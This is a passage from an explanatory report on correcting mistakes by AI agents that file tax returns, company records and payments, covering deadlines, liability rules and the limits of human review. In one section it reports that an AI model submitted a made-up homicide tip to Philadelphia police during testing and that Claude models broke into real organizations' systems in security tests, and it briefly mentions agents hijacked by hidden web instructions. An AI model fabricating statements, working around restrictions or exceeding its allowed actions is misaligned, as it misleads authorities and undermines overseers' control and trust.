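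Docusign would require tamper-evident logs for filings that are high-risk or carry a fee. Most company filings carry a fee, so the baker's $60 annual report would need a log just as a change of officers would. Docusign also recommends writing these expectations into states' contracts with software vendors, and it sells software for managing agreements and storing evidence of who signed them. It is still sensible for someone other than the agent's seller to keep the log, since the seller may be a party to the dispute. But the proposal contains no estimate of what the logs would cost or how many disputes they would help settle.

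No secretary of state seems to have published a reply, and no US registry seems to require a log of an agent's work. Companies House, the UK's company register, has instead focused on the people behind filings, and in November 2025 it began requiring new directors to verify their identity. Identity checks address the thief better than a log does, but they wouldn't reveal that a verified director's agent had misread her lease.

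### Amending a tax return

Suppose that in August the baker finds the payment statement her agent overlooked in the spring. Her return left out $10,000 of income as a result. She can correct it by filing Form 1040-X, where she lists the original figures, the changes and the corrected figures, and explains the changes. The IRS can also start a correction, with a notice or an audit. Circular 230 requires an accountant who discovers the error to tell her promptly about it and its consequences, but the accountant can't amend the return without her. An agent could fill in Form 1040-X, but she has to sign a new declaration.

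She pays the missing $2,200 and interest. If she amends before the IRS contacts her about examining the return, Treasury regulations generally treat the extra tax as if she had reported it originally, so she avoids the $440 negligence penalty. The IRS says it usually processes an amended return in 8 to 12 weeks, but it can take 16. She may also have to amend her state return.

The strictest deadline applies when an agent's error makes a user overpay her tax. She generally has three years from filing the original return or two years from paying the tax, whichever is later, to claim a refund. If the agent missed a $2,200 deduction and she noticed four years after filing and paying, she would normally be too late to get the refund. If she underpaid, the IRS usually has three years to assess more tax, or six if she left out more than a quarter of her gross income.

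Amending a tax return doesn't erase the original, and it can't reverse every choice. A married couple who filed jointly, for example, generally can't switch to separate returns after the due date.

### Correcting or undoing a company filing

A wrong address on the baker's annual report is usually easy to fix. Someone with authority to sign for the company files an amended report or a statement of correction and pays any fee. Deadlines vary by state, and Delaware's LLC law sets none for a certificate of correction. Under that law, the corrected document takes effect from the original filing date, except for people whom the correction would substantially harm. For them, it takes effect when the company files the correction, so a supplier who relied on the uncorrected document may still be able to hold the company to it.

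The owner in Docusign's example can file another change restoring the old officers, but whoever replaced them can file again too. A state filing office normally doesn't decide who really runs a company, so a court may have to settle the dispute. In Delaware, any member or manager of an LLC can ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether a manager's removal was valid.

Colorado has a process that may be cheaper. Under a 2022 law, a person affected by a fraudulent filing can complain to the secretary of state, who can refer the case to the attorney general. If the complaint succeeds, the state marks the filing as unauthorized or fraudulent. This process suits identity theft better than a family dispute like the baker's, in which her agent misunderstood a remark about her brother.

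None of these procedures undoes what happened in the meantime. If a bank lent money to the false manager in good faith, the company may have to dispute the loan separately. If an agent dissolved the company by mistake, another business may have taken its name before the owner could revive it.

### Disputing an agent's payment

Suppose the baker gives an agent her debit card details and tells it to spend no more than $200, and it spends $900. Whether she can recover the money depends first on whether the payment was unauthorized. Regulation E, the US rule for electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, defines an unauthorized transfer as one that another person starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave her card or access code to, unless she has told the bank that this person is no longer allowed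 to make transfers. The official commentary applies this exclusion even if the person goes beyond what she allowed, and gives the example of a family member or co-worker.

No official guidance seems to explain how the rule applies to AI agents. If a bank treats the agent like the co-worker, the baker is liable for all $900. She could reply that Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, so software can't be the person she gave the card to. But the bank could answer that she gave the details to the company running the agent, or that the agent was her tool and the payment was her own.

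Her case would be stronger if a criminal had taken over the agent with hidden instructions on a web page. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorized if somebody obtained the card or code by fraud. But a hijacked agent may pay the criminal without revealing the card number, and the commentary doesn't address that. A signed payment mandate would at least show whether the purchase was within the baker's limits.

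To dispute the payment, she must notify her bank within 60 days after it sends the first statement showing the transfer. The bank then generally has 10 business days to investigate. If it returns the money provisionally, it has up to 45 or 90 days, depending on the transaction. Credit cards have a similar 60-day limit for billing errors, and federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. That cap doesn't settle the question either, because use by someone with "apparent authority" is not unauthorized.

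The baker has less protection if she pays for the scales from her company's bank account, because Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. She would have to rely on her agreement with the bank, the card network's rules and general commercial law. If the agent stayed within her limits but chose bad scales, the payment was authorized, and she needs to use the shop's return policy.

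Reversing a payment also doesn't undo what it paid for. If an agent files an annual report that the baker didn't want, the report stays on the register even if she disputes the $60 fee. The state might then treat the fee as unpaid.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

These deadlines help only if somebody notices the mistake. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18, 2026, at 11:27 p.m. The model was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On the tip form, it claimed to remember "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page.

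Anthropic discovered on September 28 that an AI agent had sent Philadelphia police a fake homicide tip 72 days earlier. It told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable and asked the company to strengthen its safeguards. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials met with Anthropic's representatives.

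The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators. The police didn't explain why. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the tip itself entered police records and the email announcing it went to spam. The spam marking kept investigators from wasting time on the tip, but it also made anyone less likely to discover it.

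Anthropic said its instructions had prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying things, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive," but had not ruled out submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incidents, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and says the incidents had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company attributed most of the behavior to "persistence," in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic said it was changing its training in response.

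The tip seems to have come from the model's poor judgment about what would do harm, which the word "destructive" left it to decide. Persistence explains the tip less well, since no instruction prohibited forms and the model had nothing to work around. In another incident from the same report, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission, which is closer to a filing agent skipping approval.

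This was a test, not a customer's filing, so no user was waiting for a receipt and might have noticed something odd. But the case does show that keeping a record achieves little by itself. Anthropic had evidence of the false submission in its test logs for 81 days, and so did the police in the website's records, where they found the tip once they knew to look.

If an agent's bad payment had gone unnoticed for that long, the baker could easily have lost her right to dispute it. With monthly statements, she would have missed the 60-day deadline if the bank had sent the statement less than 21 days after the payment, which would happen in roughly two cases out of three.

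#### Searching the logs

Software can search far more logs than people could read. Anthropic used it this way for a more serious problem, in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company didn't find until August.

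Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, about one in 52, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic published that result on September 9 and discovered the false tip 19 days later. The two findings don't conflict, because the company considers the tip much less severe, and its transcript may not have been among those searched. But a clean result covers only the logs searched and the kind of problem searched for. For instance, a filing service that searches for rejected filings won't find accepted filings with the wrong address.

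### Shortening the delay

A filing service can use software to compare three lists every day: the filings people approved, the submissions the agent made and the receipts that came back. An approval without a receipt may mean that the agent never filed. A submission without an approval means that the agent filed something it shouldn't have, and somebody can investigate the next morning. The list of submissions has to come from the software that controls the agent's internet connection, because an agent that misunderstood its instructions may not report the extra filing.

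This comparison can't detect a wrong fact in an approved filing. To catch one, the user needs an alert that states what changed. The baker has no reason to open an alert that reads "Your annual report is complete," but she might call her brother if it read "The state now lists you as the only manager." Companies House and some US states, including Colorado, offer free email alerts when somebody files a document for a company. These alerts are more useful than a message from the agent's seller if someone else's agent made the filing.

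An alert about a change of officers should also go to the people and addresses on the old record, since a thief who made the change would also confirm it. The alert has to reach somebody, so for a change that could take the company from its owner, a service could telephone if nobody acknowledges the email within a day. It shouldn't call about every routine report, or people will start ignoring the calls.

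A cooling-off period gives the user time to act on the alert. The simplest version holds an approved filing for a day or two before sending it, like the optional 48-hour window at File.Business. Some existing rules have a similar effect. The uniform LLC act, a model statute that several states have adopted, lets a company choose an effective date up to 90 days ahead and withdraw the document before that date. A taxpayer who files in February can generally send a replacement return until the April due date, and the IRS treats the replacement as the original. Couples who filed jointly can also switch to separate returns until then. Consumers in the European Union can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, but this right does not cover business purchases, such as a bakery's scales.

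A baker who needs her company to exist before she signs a lease tomorrow can't use a 48-hour hold, and a hold on an annual report could push it past the deadline. An agent that prepares the report in minutes can easily avoid the second problem by starting a few days earlier. For a change of officers, a hold of several days seems worth the inconvenience in most cases, provided that the service alerts the existing officers when the hold begins and, if any of them objects, stops the filing until a person has looked into it.

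## Whether checking keeps pace with faster filing

An agent that drafts the baker's annual report in minutes leaves her weeks to review it. But for an accountant with 400 clients, the same kind of agent can produce hundreds of drafts in one morning. Whether the accountant can keep up depends mainly on how long each review takes compared with the time she used to spend preparing the document.

### How review shrinks a 90-fold speed gain

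*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, measured how long office work takes to do and to check. The researchers collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation then compared a model's finished work with a professional's, without being told which was which. For the 220 tasks analyzed, professionals reported needing an average of 404 minutes to do the work. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to judge a result the first time they graded a task, according to monitoring software.

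GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the professionals, which works out to 4.5 minutes per task. To estimate how much of that gain would survive, the team imagined an expert who asks the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough. Her expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H,

where *M* is the model's time, *R* is the review time, *H* is the time a person needs to do the task, and *w* is the share of the model's results that are acceptable. The team counted a result as acceptable if the graders preferred it to the professional's work, which gave GPT-5 a *w* of 39%. The expert would need

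4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

so she would be only 1.12 times as fast as she was without the model. If she kept asking for new attempts until one was acceptable, she would need an average of 1/*w* attempts and would have to review each of them. That takes 113.5 ÷ 0.39, or about 291 minutes, a 1.39-fold gain.

On these figures, asking the model saves her time only if more than about 28% of its results are acceptable. Otherwise, she spends more time reviewing results than she saves. Only 12.5% of the older GPT-4o's results were acceptable, so it would have slowed her down.

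These rates are now out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for that model, although this figure counts ties as well as wins. OpenAI didn't include the test in its launch results for the later GPT-6 Astra. The table applies the formula to the GPT-5.5 score, assuming that the model and the reviewer take as long as before.

| Model | Acceptable results | Speed gain, one attempt | Speed gain, repeated attempts |
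|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| GPT-5.5 (calculated) | 84.9%, including ties | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| An instant model that is always right | 100% | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The last row shows the maximum gain. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each output, she can't work more than 404 ÷ 109, or about 3.7, times as fast, however good the model becomes. Even if GPT-5.5 took no time at all, its one-attempt gain would rise only from 2.3 to 2.4.

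The exact ceiling is uncertain. Patwardhan and colleagues used professionals' own estimates of how long the tasks took, and elsewhere in the paper they give a mean of 9.49 hours for the same tasks, which would raise the ceiling to 5.2. They also note that the formula omits the time needed to review a professional's work and the chance that this work is bad too. Including 109 minutes for a colleague's review would make the ceiling 4.7. In practice, an expert would also improve her instructions after a failed attempt and review the next one faster.

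Other simplifications in the formula make the model look better than it is. The model did worse on longer tasks, so an expert would have to redo those more often than the formula's averages imply. The formula also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 results that had been judged worse than a professional's and rated about 3% of them catastrophic, which is roughly one in 55 of all GPT-5's results.

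But most of the results that lost the comparison were still usable. The experts rated only 29% of them as bad or catastrophic. If the expert had redone only those, GPT-5 would have made her about 2.2 times as fast in 2025. A filing that loses such a comparison is less likely to be usable, because a return that omits a required form is wrong even if the rest is excellent.

A more serious problem for filings is that the formula assumes the reviewer always recognizes unacceptable work. Suppose she misses half of GPT-5's unacceptable results. She redoes about 30% of the tasks instead of 61%, her average time falls from 360 minutes to 237, and her speed gain rises from 1.12 to 1.7. A firm that measured only speed would count her as more productive because she missed errors.

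### The ceiling for a tax return

The 109-minute figure doesn't cover tax reviews, because Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that required personal information, proprietary software or communication with other people, and preparing a return usually involves all three. A firm can find its own maximum speedup by dividing the human time a filing used to take by the time its review takes now.

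Suppose an accountant used to spend five hours preparing the baker's complicated return and one hour reviewing it. An agent now prepares it in five minutes, and she still reviews it for an hour. If 36% of such returns are wrong, she finds every error and each correction takes 30 minutes, the average is

5 + 60 + 0.36 × 30 ≈ 76 minutes.

With an agent preparing returns, the accountant works 4.7 times as fast as before. Her review still takes an hour, so it has grown from a sixth of the work to about four-fifths, and even a perfect, instant agent would make her only six times as fast. When sellers promise a return "in minutes," they usually mean preparation, so a buyer should ask whether that time includes the accountant's review.

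The baker may care more about when the filing is done than about how many hours of work it takes. If forming her company takes ten business days, nine of them at the state's office, a ten-minute review would hardly change the date. The review would delay her only if no reviewer was available right away or the reviewer had to wait for her.

Review takes time from both the reviewer and the person who answers the reviewer's questions. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a survey of research on software development, cites Google's finding that a programmer spends about 60 minutes of active work getting an average change through review. The baker would similarly have to find her lease or explain a bank deposit. An agent can reduce this work by asking her for the documents before the reviewer starts.

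### When programmers outran their reviewers

The most detailed evidence about what happens when output grows faster than review comes from a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes (pull requests) at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months to account for company-wide trends.

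Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. In the more cautious comparison, the researchers attributed a gain of about 1.5-fold to developers' own use of AI, and they couldn't tell how much of the rest came from AI. Even the smaller figure is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI.

Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up most of the difference with automated review:

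| | Before the increase | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, compared with early 2025 | 100 | 310 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated review | 19% | 84% |

The change looks larger in absolute numbers. For every 11 pull requests that nobody reviewed before the increase, there were about 99 afterward. For every 39 that received a written comment, there were about 65, a 1.7-fold rise. The number of reviewers grew almost as much, so the company increased the amount of careful reviewing mainly by involving more people. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may read carefully and approve without commenting, so comments are only a rough measure of attention.

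Careful reviews didn't get faster either. Among pull requests with a written comment, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from the first saved change to completion. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes went through without this kind of review.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that such measures miss many defects. For a filing service, a steady number of amendments would be even weaker evidence that quality had held up, because customers rarely amend an error they haven't noticed.

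A much larger study suggests that many of the gains from writing code faster disappear before the software reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched AI users among more than 100,000 developers with similarly active people from a year earlier. After adopting everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers saved 180% more batches of code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. The release figure may understate the gain, since one release can contain more changes than before.

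Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by estimating that extra AI output is a poor substitute for human effort in later steps, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simplified model with one step and equal weight on both inputs, doubling AI output while human effort stays fixed raises final output by about 21%. Unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%. They warn that their estimates may not apply outside software.

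### What carries over to filings

In the programming evidence, one well-funded company with skilled reviewers let more work through without human review when its output target exceeded its review capacity. A filing service under similar pressure could do the same, but an accountant bound by Circular 230 couldn't leave returns unread.

Another difference is that programmers can always write more code, while the baker owes one annual report a year however easy it becomes to prepare. If the number of filings stays the same, the hours saved on preparation can go to checking. Suppose a firm used to spend six hours on each of 1,000 returns, including an hour of review. With agents, it could double the review to two hours, add time for corrections and still cut its total work by nearly two-thirds.

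Many firms therefore create their own shortage of review time when they use the savings to take on more clients or employ fewer people. Some filings, such as company registrations, amended returns and benefit applications, could also become more common as they get cheaper. Government offices would then have to do part of the extra checking.

The closest field evidence on accountants is encouraging, although it concerns bookkeeping. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients per week and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. They also shifted about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as quality assurance and talking to clients.

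If working hours stayed the same, 55% more clients meant about 35% less time for each. That figure covers all the work for a client, so it doesn't show whether review time fell. The firms' ledgers became 12% more detailed. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, gives the example of splitting payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. More detail makes records easier to check, but the added categories can still be wrong.

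The firms had chosen to use AI, so they may have been better run or growing faster than others. Choi and Xie gave this self-selection as one reason for planning a randomized experiment. Murray also reported that accountants mostly used AI for bookkeeping and made little use of it for tax strategy or audits. A bookkeeper can compare the month's entries with the bank statement and correct a mistake before anyone relies on it, but a mistake in a tax return may not be found until after the return has been filed with the IRS.

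Senior accountants tended to step in when the software's confidence fell, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when it was flagged as uncertain. A firm that moves its junior preparers into review may therefore add many hours of checking without catching many more errors.

### Two models of limited review capacity

Economists have begun to model what happens when producing work becomes cheap but judging it still takes people. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, uses a simple formula for the share of work that gets checked:

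checked share = m + (1 − m) × V ÷ (κG), up to 100%.

Here *m* is the share of checking that software can do at any volume, *V* is the human time available, *G* is the number of drafts, and κ (kappa) is the human time each draft needs. In Gan's example, software does 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the number of drafts doubles and the staff stays the same, people can cover only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%. If software could do all the checking, the share would stay at 100%.

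Automating more of the checking can raise the checked share by more than the formula first suggests, because it also reduces κ. Suppose that after the number of drafts doubles, software takes over half of what people had been checking. Software now does 60% of the checking, and each draft needs half as much human time. The same staff can therefore cover half of the part left to them instead of a quarter, so the checked share becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, which is higher than before the drafts doubled.

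The formula treats work as either checked or unchecked, but reviewers can also check everything less thoroughly. Gan's data from ICLR, a large AI research conference, fit that pattern. The conference has kept up with submissions since 2021 at about four reviews per paper, but reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers have reported less confidence. The data don't establish that AI caused these changes.

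Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue more broadly and pessimistically that the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check will widen. In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify falls in what they call the "runaway risk zone."

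Firms may still use the unchecked work because they keep the savings and other people bear part of the harm. The baker has a similar incentive to skip a review when the IRS is unlikely to find the error.

Catalini and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the future supply of reviewers, because people learn to judge work by doing it. An accountant who has prepared 500 returns knows where clients forget income, but a trainee may never learn this if agents prepare the returns. Gan models the same effect with a delay, because a drop in hiring doesn't reduce the number of senior reviewers until the trainees who weren't hired would have become senior. Gan notes that this prediction remains untested. A firm could protect itself by having trainees prepare some returns from the original documents and compare them with the agent's. This would slow those returns down but give the firm an independent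 check on the agent.

The pessimistic argument is weaker for filings that software can verify. Comparing an address with the state's register takes almost no human time, and a tested calculation engine can recompute a tax balance as often as needed. The argument is stronger for facts that appear in no document and for legal choices that require judgment. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence if both systems have the same blind spots.

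### What a firm can do when drafts pile up

Suppose a tax firm has one reviewer, who works 40 hours a week and spends 100 minutes on each return, so she can review 24 a week. The firm's agents prepare 40 returns a week for the ten weeks before the April deadline. The firm has four ways to respond, and it can combine them.

The firm can let a backlog form, which would grow by 16 returns a week and reach 160 by the deadline, or nearly seven more weeks of work. Clients can generally get an extension until October to file, but not to pay, so the firm would still need a good estimate of each client's tax by April.

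Queues can be long even when a reviewer has enough time on average, because drafts arrive unevenly. In the simplest textbook model, with drafts arriving at random and reviews varying in length, the average wait is

review time × u ÷ (1 − u),

where *u* is the share of her time that the reviewer is busy. With 100-minute reviews, a draft waits less than seven working hours if she is busy 80% of the time, but almost 32 if she is busy 95% of the time. A firm that tries to keep its reviewers fully occupied will therefore lose much of the speed it bought the agent for.

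The firm could also add reviewers. Reviewing forty returns a week takes about 67 hours, so the firm would have to find someone to cover another 27 hours. Each review would stay as thorough, and the firm may already employ former preparers who could do the work. But qualified people are hardest to hire in March, when other firms want them too.

The reviewer could instead spend 60 minutes on each return and finish all 40. She may then catch a smaller share of the errors, although research on time pressure is mixed. She would lose little if the 40 minutes she cuts from each return were spent checking arithmetic that software can recompute, but she would probably miss more of the errors that matter if they were spent on questions about missing income.

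Finally, the firm could review only 60% of the returns and file the other 160 without review by the end of the season. IRS guidance rules this out for practitioners, but a service that files annual reports has more freedom. Skipping the lowest-risk reports would do less harm than skipping whichever arrive last.

The software company's experience suggests that faster filing is likely to lead to less review where the rules allow it. Where the law requires a review of every filing, it is more likely to lead to quicker reviews, which are harder for outsiders to detect.

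### Can review time fall safely?

Less human review can be reasonable if agents make fewer mistakes and software catches more of those that remain, because an hour of an accountant's checking may then be worth less than it costs.

Review saves less money as agents make fewer errors. In the earlier example of complex returns, 36% were wrong, and an hour of review cost $150, caught half of the errors and saved $270 on average. If only 4% of returns were wrong, the same review would save $30, enough to pay for 12 minutes. A reviewer may not catch half of the errors in that time, especially since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But requiring a full hour would cost the client far more than it saved her.

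Customers can also be better off when a smaller share of filings gets checked. Suppose a service submits 1,000 filings, 30% of its drafts are wrong, and reviewers examine 60% of the drafts and catch half of the errors in them. The service submits 210 wrong filings. A better agent then cuts the error rate to 10%, the volume doubles, and reviewers can examine only 40% of the drafts, still catching half of the errors in them. The service now submits 160 wrong filings out of 2,000. The danger is that a service with growing volume might cut its checking because it assumes the agent has improved. If the error rate had stayed at 30%, 480 of the 2,000 filings would be wrong.

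Software checks can shorten a review without making it less thorough, but only for some parts of the work. Suppose the accountant's hour consists of 25 minutes tracing figures and rechecking calculations, 20 minutes on legal choices and 15 minutes looking for omissions. If software did the tracing and rechecking perfectly, she would need 35 minutes, and her maximum speed gain would rise from six-fold to about ten-fold. A much larger gain would require software that can also find missing income or judge whether a worker is an employee. Matching bank deposits with reported income could help find missing income, but not cash that was never deposited.

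Better agents alone may not stop total review time from growing with the number of filings. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, divides human effort into explaining the task, checking the result, correcting errors and breaking the work into pieces. In this model, each takes time in proportion to the size of the job. A better agent might cut the human time per return from 60 minutes to 15, but twice as many returns would still take twice as long. Liang acknowledges that this conclusion assumes, among other things, that people have to inspect a share of the output. It can fail if a machine can verify correctness.

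Random sampling can also keep review time from growing with the number of filings. If a random sample of 299 filings contains no errors, that supports an error rate below 1%, whether the service submits 10,000 filings or 100,000. At three minutes per filing, an employee can check the sample in about 15 hours, while checking all 100,000 would take 5,000 hours. But a 1% error rate would still mean about 1,000 wrong filings in 100,000.

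Sampling works better for large services with standardized filings. If the seller replaces the model every month, a service with 100,000 filings a month can easily spend another 15 hours checking a new sample. An accounting firm with 400 varied returns a year would have to check three-quarters of them to reach a sample of 299, and it would have little reason to expect a result for wage earners with simple returns to hold for clients with foreign accounts. The firm has to review every return anyway.

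The best way to test whether a shorter review is safe is to compare it with a longer one. A firm could randomly assign returns to a 20-minute or a 60-minute review and have an independent expert recheck them before filing. If the longer review leaves 4% of returns wrong and the shorter one leaves 8%, the firm would need about 550 returns in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few small firms could do this alone, but a software seller or a professional association could run the test across many firms and publish the review times along with the errors.

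A service that cuts its review staff also needs a plan for weeks when it has to check more again. Suppose it submits 2,000 annual reports a month in one state and normally checks only a sample. The state then changes its form, and the service wants a person to review every report until the agent has shown that it can complete the new form correctly. At three minutes each, that takes 100 hours in the first month, and the people who used to do it may be gone. The service can keep some trained reviewers in other jobs, but it should also have software that keeps the agent from submitting reports faster than people review them. Agents can prepare annual reports weeks before they are due, so most drafts could wait for review without missing a deadline.
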